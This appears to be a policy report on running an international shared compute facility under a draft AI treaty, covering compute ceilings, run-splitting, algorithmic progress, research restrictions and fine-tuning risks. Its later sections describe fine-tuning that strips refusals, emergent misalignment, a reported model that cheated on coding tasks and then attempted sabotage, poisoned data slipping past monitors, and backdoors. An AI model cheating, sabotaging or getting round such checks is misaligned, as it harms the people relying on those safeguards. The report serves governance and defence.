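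Governments disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. In the EU, the pressure is to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. According to *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would be covered. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and the Commission had not committed to a change. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

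Raising the threshold over time makes sense for a law aimed at the most advanced models, because their size keeps growing. A pool's ceiling, however, is meant to prevent dangerous models from being made at all. A model does not become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one, and as methods improve, smaller runs can produce equally dangerous models. The pool's ceiling therefore has to come down over time.

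### Post-training as large as training

A ceiling that covers only the initial training would miss much of what makes recent models capable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model marks the attempts, and further training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. This used to add little computation to a model's training. In a chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, reinforcement learning used about as much computation as the initial training. If Epoch AI's total is right, the reinforcement learning took around 2.5 x 10^26 FLOP, or 2,500 times the draft treaty's limit for work on an existing model.

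Reinforcement learning also makes applications harder to read, because the model writes most of its own training text. Suppose an applicant wants to improve the 70-billion-parameter model with a million maths problems of 200 tokens each. The formula puts one pass over those problems at 8.4 x 10^19 FLOP, which looks trivial. But if the model makes 64 attempts at each problem and every attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, it writes 640 billion tokens. Writing a token costs two operations per parameter and training on it costs six, so the job needs

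8 x (7 x 10^10) x (6.4 x 10^11) = 3.6 x 10^23 FLOP,

more than 4,000 times the naive estimate. The application form should therefore ask for the number of attempts and their maximum length as well as the size of the dataset.

### Computation from elsewhere

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". The student gets part of the benefit of the teacher's training, which may have taken place years earlier in another country. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, one pass through them with a 70-billion-parameter student would take 1.7 x 10^21 FLOP. That is below even the draft treaty's approval line, and less than a two-thousandth of what R1 had needed. The student solved 70 percent of the problems in an American mathematics contest, compared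 with 80 percent for R1.

The European Commission leaves the teacher model's training out of the student model's total but counts the computation used to generate private training data, including text the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Publicly available model-written text doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

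A pool could adopt most of this. Counting the compute used to generate training data would close the gap illustrated by the software company whose 2,000 chips only run inference. A 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 x 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions. The office can add that to the total for any model trained on those solutions, provided that the training also takes place in the facility.

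It would be a mistake to add the teacher model's training compute to the student's total, because a school's homework helper trained on a frontier model's answers would then count as a frontier run. It would be more useful to require applicants to name every teacher model and every source of model-written data, and to send a project to the review board if its teacher is more capable than anything the pool would permit.

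Applicants may not know how much computation was used to train a model they downloaded, because many developers keep that figure secret. Epoch AI estimates missing figures from models' scores on standard tests. The office could use the same method to flag declarations that look too low. If a model scores like one trained with 10^25 FLOP but its owner declares 10^23, the likely explanations include distillation and undeclared training.

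### Splitting a run

The four universities that each asked for 2,500 chips were splitting a run between applicants. One applicant can also split a run over time. It can train a model with 9 x 10^23 FLOP, save the weights, and return later to train it with another 9 x 10^23, calling the second job fine-tuning. Each job is below 10^24 FLOP, but the total is 1.8 x 10^24. The applicant can also train several copies of a model separately on different data and then average their weights.

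Splitting a run between sites is harder to catch. Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own data centres, and that governments with legal thresholds rely on developers' self-reported figures. To catch it, other monitored data centres would have to share their compute totals with the shared facility, at least for models that move between them.

A limit on the number of chips would not help much, because an applicant can run fewer chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Within the facility, a complete account of chip-hours is the better defence. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could record all its jobs and then show that too few hours remain for a forbidden run. The account would have to be very accurate, because the facility can do 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP in a year and a hidden run of 10^24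 FLOP would take less than 1 percent of that. Measuring what a job really used is a separate problem.

### Biology models

Some scientific models are larger than the draft treaty's ban allows. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 x 10^24 FLOP. (The formula gives less than half of that for its 771 billion distinct tokens, because the model read the tokens more than once.) Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA. It has 40 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion tokens, so

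6 x (4 x 10^10) x (9.3 x 10^12) = 2.2 x 10^24 FLOP.

A pool with a flat ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to refuse both models, although biologists use them for ordinary research. Neither model would probably count as general-purpose under the EU's guidelines. The European Commission gives a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model that is too narrow to qualify.

Smaller biology models are not necessarily safer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of the ceiling. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked. Whether a similar model could help someone design a human virus depends far more on its training data than on its size, which is why Evo 2's developers left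 out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also warns that small, specialised tools can do significant harm.

A ceiling is thus a reasonable first filter for general-purpose models and a poor one for biology.

### How fast a fixed ceiling loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every h months, then after m months a run at the ceiling does the work of one that is

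2^(m/h)

times as large and uses the original methods.

The usual estimate of h, 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) used it as one of four measures of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate with a faster rate, about sixfold a year for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) obtains such estimates by putting models on a common scale of capability and looking for later ones that match an earlier score with less training.

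| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 2 x 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| halving every 14.3 months | 1.8 times | 5.1 years |
| halving every 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 3 years |
| newer estimate for modern models | 6 times | 1.7 years |

At the middle rate, a ceiling set near the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run would, within three years, permit the equivalent of a run twenty times larger. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 with the methods of August 2025 in mind, and that ceiling has already loosened in the 16 months since. To keep the same level of caution, a pool that opened in December 2026 would need a ceiling of about 2.7 x 10^23, or 9 x 10^22 at the faster rate.

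These rates may not hold for small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and compared the computation they needed. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at reaching an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. For small runs, they put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100-fold, compared with the 2024 analysis's estimate of 22,000-fold. That is a gain of less than about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5.

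If the pattern continues, the 10^22 approval line will loosen more slowly than the 10^24 ban. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than anything near either line. They also covered only initial training and did not measure what a small model can gain from distillation. The office should test its assumptions before relying on the slower rate.

### Budgets, fields and review dates

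The most useful fix is a cumulative budget, which limits the FLOP that one applicant, or one model and its descendants, may use across all runs in a period. The budget for a model keeps people from evading the ceiling by splitting a large run into smaller ones over time, and the budget for an applicant keeps them from getting more compute by starting a new model whenever the old one reaches its limit.

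The office needs a record of which model each new model was built from, and it should add up the additional training along each branch separately. Thousands of people may start from the same open model, and training by strangers should not use up an agriculture ministry's allowance. Suppose the pool uses the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 for additional training of existing models. The ministry adds 3.5 x 10^21 to an open model for its farmers. A company then adds 6 x 10^22 to the ministry's model, which brings the branch to 6.35 x 10^22. If the company wants to merge its model with another descendant of the same open model that has had 5 x 10^22 of additional training, the total becomes 1.135 x 10^23 and the office refuses. The European Commission adds up the compute used for merged weights in the same way.

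The members might allow each applicant 10^24 FLOP a year across all models, and count companies under common control as one applicant. Universities need different treatment, since forty unrelated laboratories may belong to one legal entity. The office could give each laboratory its own budget and combine the budgets of laboratories that share weights, training code or funders. It could also follow a proposal by Egan and Heim, described by Ansari, and send automatic warnings at set fractions of a budget, so that users know they are near the limit before a job stops.

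Separate ceilings by field would help with the scientific models. Biden's order set a precedent by putting its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP but using a thousandth of that, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A pool could let weather models run well past the general ceiling and send any model trained on the genes or proteins of dangerous pathogens to the review board, whatever its size. The general ceiling should not apply to everyone. The Brazilian crop model, for example, would exceed the updated limit of 2.7 x 10^23 FLOP at 3 x 10^23, although it only analyzes satellite images.

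A higher ceiling for weather models would give applicants a reason to call a general model a weather model. Staff can check that label before the run more easily than they can check motives, because a weather model trains on temperature, pressure and wind data and has no use for 15 trillion tokens of web text. Mixed models, such as one that answers questions about satellite images in plain language, should fall under the stricter of the two ceilings.

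The members also have to decide when to revise the numbers. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for annual meetings and for reviews every couple of months. At the usual rate of progress, a ceiling left unchanged loosens by a factor of 1.6 in six months and 2.7 in a year. The voting rule may matter more than the interval between reviews. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either refuses, the old threshold returns and continues to loosen.

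The members could reverse that default. The ceiling would fall by half every year unless they voted to keep it where it was, and the office would test models trained near the limit to see whether halving was too fast or too slow. Many applicants would lose little, since better methods would let them do the same work with less compute. Fields where methods improve more slowly would need exceptions, which the members would have to grant openly. A falling ceiling would still not stop an applicant from using experiments far below it to learn how to build a frontier model somewhere else.

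## Small experiments that advance frontier AI

Researchers normally test a new training method on small models before using it on large ones. Suppose a university asks for 64 chips for a day to test a different way of adjusting a model's weights. The job takes about 2 x 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the updated ceiling, and the resulting model is too weak to be useful. But if the method saves a fifth of the computation, every later training run can get a quarter more out of the same chips, including runs in countries outside the agreement. The method may be only a few lines of code, which a researcher can memorize and take home.

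### What 36 methods took to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing such discoveries have needed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft treaty. He started from two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 innovations that these models or their predecessors used in pretraining, the initial training before any fine-tuning. For each innovation, he estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

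| Innovation | FLOP in the published experiments | Time on all 10,000 chips | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017), the design behind most language models | 4 x 10^19 | 10 seconds | less than 1 |
| PTD-P (2021), a way to divide training among thousands of chips | negligible | | 485 |
| FlashAttention (2022), a faster way to do part of the transformer's arithmetic | 6.2 x 10^20 | 2.6 minutes | 2.6 |
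| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022), a rule for balancing model size and data | 1.05 x 10^23 | 7 hours | unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (2024), training a model to guess several tokens ahead | 3.85 x 10^23 | 27 hours | unknown |

Nine of the innovations, or a quarter, took a negligible amount of computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The researchers knew the trained model would come out the same, so they only had to run and time a few steps, although this sometimes took hundreds of chips.

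Barnett then found that half of the 36 would have been possible with total computation capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, and about half with hardware capped at eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

The draft treaty's limits are much looser than either of those caps. By Barnett's figures, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and a single run below that size would need no approval. All 36 took less than 10^24. The imaginary facility could repeat every experiment in the catalogue in a little over four days. Nor would the office prevent much by turning such work away, because 16 unsupervised chips can do about 2 x 10^23 FLOP in a year, more than 35 of the 36 needed. (At least eight of the innovations did come from experiments on faster hardware than that.)

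Excluding the negligible cases, the computation behind a new method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper hardware does not explain the rise. If the trend continues, a typical method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might begin to matter. But researchers tend to use the chips they have. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that suit small budgets.

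His figures omit most of the later work of confirming a method on larger models, anything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret, and failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers. They also cover only pretraining, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. And they count every innovation equally, whether it saved 5 percent or changed the whole field, so half of the innovations could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

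### Whether small gains survive at large scale

If methods that work on small models often failed on large ones, a ceiling would slow research after all, because nobody could tell which ideas would work at scale. Some methods do lose much of their advantage as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, which are rules for adjusting the weights during training. The best were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The results of the university's 64-chip experiment might well weaken at larger scale too. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

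Other methods give larger gains at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their small experiments and estimated the transformer's advantage at about 350-fold at the training scale of 2023. They also describe how small runs misled researchers at OpenAI in 2020. The researchers used fairly small models to work out how to divide computation between parameters and data, and they put too much into parameters. The Chinchilla experiments corrected this two years later with larger models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on computing may slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, contrary to Barnett's conclusion. A University of Chicago team reached a similar view in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finding that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate.

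This evidence also has weaknesses. Epoch AI points out that the 2023 figure extrapolates a trend across about five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and testing data takes little compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, which the facility does in under three seconds, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models, but they did not train any.

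Even if the sceptics are right about scale, that does not help the pool much. The transformer's advantage was already too large to overlook in the small experiments. The Chinchilla experiments, the standard example of a discovery that needed size, used 1.05 x 10^23 FLOP in total, well below the updated ceiling. To make discovery hard, the members would have to set the ceiling low enough to exclude the Brazilian crop model too.

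### Agents as researchers

The software company with 2,000 chips for inference could also advance AI research by running AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting it. None of the agents' work would count towards the run ceiling.

Suppose the company's model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, which comes to 7.4 x 10^10 FLOP per token. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so assume they reach only 4 percent of their top speed:

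2,000 x 10^15 x 0.04 / (7.4 x 10^10) = 1.1 million tokens per second.

That is enough for about 20,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, or rather fewer if they have long files to read.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from a leading laboratory that bear on what 20,000 agents could do for AI research. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a person, whereas before June they had worked less than the people did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

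Hours of agent time are a poor measure of discovery, as OpenAI concedes. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked at results instead. It studied Anthropic and found that the capabilities of the company's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speed-up, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

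Inventing a method seems harder for agents than helping with one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to find a training technique as good as a published human one they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Agents in a pool would probably speed up a human team's work well before they could replace the team.

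AI systems doing research would also need chips to test their ideas, and it is unclear how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data from four laboratories between 2014 and 2024. Labour could substitute for computing in one model, but not in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models. Until someone settles this, the office should treat a large inference allocation and a series of small training jobs from the same applicant as one research programme.

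If the agents run on a hosted model, staff could at least measure the problem. OpenAI sorts its own agents' output by type of research work, such as designing experiments, writing code or monitoring runs. The pool's staff could use a similar method to notice when a coding assistant spends most of its time on training software, but they would have more trouble telling whether the software was for a language model or a weather model.

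### A list of restricted topics

The members could restrict the research itself. Article VIII of the draft treaty covers four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed
- methods of training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to evade the FLOP limits
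- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would class each topic as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply chips for it, so a pool that admitted such a project would be in breach. The article exempts research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

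Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that if methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They do not want anyone to monitor home computers. They also fear that methods could improve suddenly, with no warning that the compute ceiling had become too high.

The list is hard to apply because it doesn't define its adverbs numerically. An optimizer that saves 30 percent is probably not a dramatic improvement, but small savings add up. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of changes, most of which gave less than a twofold gain alone, the total gain was 7.9-fold, though multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Narrowing the list to "frontier" research would not make it clearer, since *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreement among competing definitions of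 frontier AI, which are based on relative capability, risk or training compute.

Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, and safety researchers often improve capabilities too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed that they could train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into useful assistants, and ChatGPT depended on it. An office with this list would have had good grounds to refuse the work. Automated research can also advance both safety and capabilities. OpenAI hopes that its automated researcher will also do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions, but says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace.

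Poorer members would lose the most, because they want research to reduce the computation that AI needs. One of the 36 innovations is LLM.int8(), a 2022 method for running large models in less memory. It lets people use models that would not otherwise fit on their hardware, and it is in Barnett's catalogue because it also contributed to DeepSeek-V3. The members could exempt methods that only reduce the hardware needed to run finished models. That would help the agriculture ministry serve more farmers with the same chips, but halving the hardware needed for inference would also double the number of agents that the software company could run.

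A list of permitted methods would be easier for staff to use. Scher and colleagues propose one for medium-sized runs, with inspectors checking that the code uses only listed methods. The list would barely affect most applicants, such as hospitals and weather services, which rarely invent training methods. But it would also exclude new safety techniques, which someone would have to test before they could be added.

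### Declarations, secrecy or acceptance

Under a lighter system, applicants would state the purpose of each experiment and the office would audit a sample afterwards. If it examined 5 percent of small jobs at random, a team that ran 20 forbidden experiments would have a 64 percent chance of having at least one examined:

1 - 0.95^20 = 0.64.

Safety and efficiency research could go ahead without delay, and a small university would only have to fill in a short form. The weakness is that an audit comes after the discovery, so a team would keep what it learned even if the office expelled it. Honest researchers can also discover a powerful method by accident, so the form should require them to report any large reduction in training compute before they tell anyone else.

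Publication controls would apply at that point. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private person came up with it. A pool could let researchers experiment freely and withhold the few results that would help frontier training most. In a facility shared by rivals, though, the researchers who found a secret method would still know it. If they were Chinese, American officials would want to see it, and vice versa. Secrecy would also favour rich laboratories, which can rediscover a method themselves, over poor ones, which rely on reading about it. And it conflicts with the condition that lets researchers with military grants use the facility if they publish.

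Publishing a method also favors some developers over others. If the largest gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the biggest developers benefit most. Their advantage matters a great deal while companies outside the pool still train frontier models, but much less if the cap holds everywhere.

Finally, the members could accept that some small experiments will advance frontier AI, admit them on any subject, and lower the ceiling faster to compensate. This is the best outcome for safety researchers and poorer members. Another argument for it is that people can do much of the same work on 16 chips at home. It fails if a sudden breakthrough makes the ceiling too high before the members next revise it. The members would also be paying for research that weakens their own agreement.

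Refusing workloads on a topic may achieve less than it seems to, because researchers find other uses for the chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable class of models for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing assigned to that class for one kind of training fell by 59 percent, but other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing.

If the treaty left the pool a choice, the pool should accept small experiments that an applicant could run on 16 chips anyway, and require a declared purpose and possible audit for larger ones. It should prohibit outright only the second item in Article VIII, training methods designed to escape monitoring, since poorer members have little legitimate need for them. The review board should review projects that use large groups of agents to work on general-purpose training methods, however few FLOP they use for training.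 The pool should share methods that let existing models run on less compute with every member at the same time, so that a ministry with 100 chips gets them as soon as a company with 2,000.

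## Fine-tuning that removes safeguards or adds dangerous skills

Some cheap training jobs are dangerous even though they don't advance AI research. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help growing a pathogen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that fine-tuning may undo this training in minutes for tens of dollars, even if the model can resist thousands of fine-tuning steps.

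O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, attacked their own models with more fine-tuning than any earlier study they compared. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, which by the usual formula takes

6 x (6.9 x 10^9) x (3.05 x 10^8) = 1.3 x 10^19 FLOP.

The hypothetical facility could do that fine-tuning run in about three seconds. The run uses roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute that the draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model, so a size limit low enough to stop it would stop nearly all fine-tuning.

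### Three harms to keep apart

Fine-tuning that removes safeguards adds no new knowledge to a model, but it makes the model answer requests it would have refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the safeguards from gpt-oss-120b shortly before OpenAI published its weights. They did this by rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a difficult science test.

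Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The protection quickly failed. The agriculture ministry could therefore weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on text about maize.

Fine-tuning can also add a skill the model lacked, for instance by training it on a laboratory's records of failed experiments. The model's refusals may still work perfectly. As with the hospitals' model of respiratory viruses, the skill can help develop both medicines and weapons.

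Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in ways nobody intended. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect under several other conditions, including reinforcement learning. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggest that models learn general bad behaviour because it is more stable than a narrow fault and fits the training examples better.

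In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4o experiment said that the effect nearly vanished when the prompts asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so an office that only counted refusals would have passed it. The researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then attempted sabotage when researchers used it for safety research.

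### OpenAI's worst-case test

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore had its own researchers fine-tune it as an attacker might. The researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on specialist biology data and on using a web browser. In a separate run, they trained it on hacking competitions.

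On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20 percent. The tuned version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal biology tests, by one point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. The hacking run achieved little, and no version could break into any of the five simulated networks without hints.

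OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that safety advisers at OpenAI judged the fine-tuned model below the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The advisers also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

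This is better evidence than a count of refusals, but it has gaps. Wallace and colleagues had little training data for some skills, and they did not tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models. They also expected even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold. Other developers have been slow to adopt the method. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

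### Which models to host, and how much access to give

The office can first limit these harms when it chooses which models to host. It could prefer models that never learned the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did no worse in other subjects. They also remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, which took about 17 hours on two chips. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

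By contrast, methods that try to make a finished model forget things it has learned are fragile. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Filtering training data does not help if a user pastes the missing information into a prompt, because the model can read it there. When O'Brien and colleagues combined such prompts with fine-tuning, every defence they tried failed. They also tested only small models' knowledge, using multiple-choice questions, which is only indirect evidence about the ability to make a weapon. Light filtering may achieve little, since OpenAI roughly halved the biology text in several of gpt-oss's datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a generally comparable model trained on the full amount.

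Among honest users, a virologist loses the most from being given a model with little knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material, which the model can search while it works for them. This suits a pooled facility because the office can give one project access to the database and remove that access when the project ends.

The office could use *TamperBench* (2026) to compare how well candidate models resist tampering. The toolkit has been used to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack.

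Next, the office decides how much of a hosted model an applicant can touch.

| Access | What the applicant can do | What can still go wrong | What it costs an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| service only | send questions and receive answers, which pass through the office's filters | prompts that trick the model into answering | the model cannot learn from the user's own records |
| adapter | train a small set of extra weights while the original ones stay fixed and hidden | the adapter removes refusals or adds a skill | results may be worse on tasks far from the original training |
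| full weights | change or study any part of the model | all of the above, and theft of the model | longer vetting, and work confined to a secured part of the facility |

An adapter for a model with 70 billion parameters might have 200 million weights, or 0.3 percent as many. If something goes wrong, staff can delete the adapter and still have the original model. But O'Brien and colleagues used adapters in half of their fine-tuning attacks, so the office should screen an adapter as carefully as any other tuning job. Most applicants need only an adapter, but researchers who study a model's internal workings need the full weights, and refusing them access would hold back safety research.

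Even service-only access is not completely safe, since heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to trick prompts, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

### Checking the data and testing the result

Staff can search an applicant's training data for hazardous material before the job starts. This catches careless applicants and open attempts at misuse, and it leaves a record that the office can consult if the model later causes trouble. The search also raises many false alarms. The keyword filter used by O'Brien and colleagues flagged 9.4 percent of documents from the last phase of training, and a second program that judged their meaning cleared almost half of those. Those documents were general text, whereas nearly every page of a virology laboratory's files would contain a flagged word, so a specialist would have to read a sample. Applicants would also need assurance that their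 data stays secret.

Harmful data can pass such a screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small research model and a monitor similar to those Anthropic relies on. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), also using small models, found that checking a dataset in isolation can miss the harm the data will do. The facility should therefore never approve a model on a clean result alone.

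The office also has to test the model before and after tuning. It needs separate tests for refusals, hazardous knowledge and behaviour on unrelated tasks, because a model can pass one and fail another. In the test before tuning, refusals can hide hazardous knowledge. If staff had tested gpt-oss as released, they would have recorded a score of zero on biological threats and might later have blamed an applicant for adding knowledge the model already had. They should therefore also test a private copy with refusals removed.

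Small tests miss rare failures. If a tuned model complies with 2 percent of dangerous requests, the chance that 100 test requests reveal nothing is

0.98^100 = 0.13,

or about one in eight. With 300 requests it falls to 0.2 percent. No reasonable number of ordinary questions will find a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Testing would delay most applicants only briefly. The agriculture ministry's model might fail the refusal test through no fault of the ministry. The office should then repair the model, for example by adding proper refusals to the training data, and not count the failure against the ministry.

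### Where the tuned model may go

Once a model has passed, the office can still restrict its use. For a model with hazardous skills, it might admit only named users, log their questions and the model's answers, and block certain subjects. These limits contain problems that the tests missed, because staff can withdraw the model when one appears. They do not stop a named user from copying out useful answers, and they do not suit every project. The ministry, for example, cannot name every farmer who will send a question, so its model needs automatic filters instead of a list of users.

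Letting the weights leave the facility is the only decision the office cannot reverse. Anyone who has them can fine-tune them again and ignore any conditions on their use. Before release, staff should therefore assess what the model could do after a determined attacker had fine-tuned it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Adapters need the same assessment if their base model is public, since anyone who has the adapter can download the base model and combine the two.

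The office could also compare the attacked model with models that are already public, and release it if it adds little. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a dangerous advance. The office could guard against this by comparing every release with the models that were public on one fixed date.

Keeping all tuned weights inside the facility would be safer but would burden honest users. Suppose farmers send the ministry's 70-billion-parameter model a million questions a day, and each takes 1,000 tokens. At the low efficiency assumed earlier for generating text, the ministry would need about 40 chips for as long as the service runs. Farmers would also lose the service if the pool suspended their country. When an applicant has tuned a public model on harmless data and the result passes the attack test, the office should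 let the applicant take the weights out.

### How much a model helps someone in a laboratory

How strict these controls should be depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the internet alone. The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little uplift. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus-production task used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

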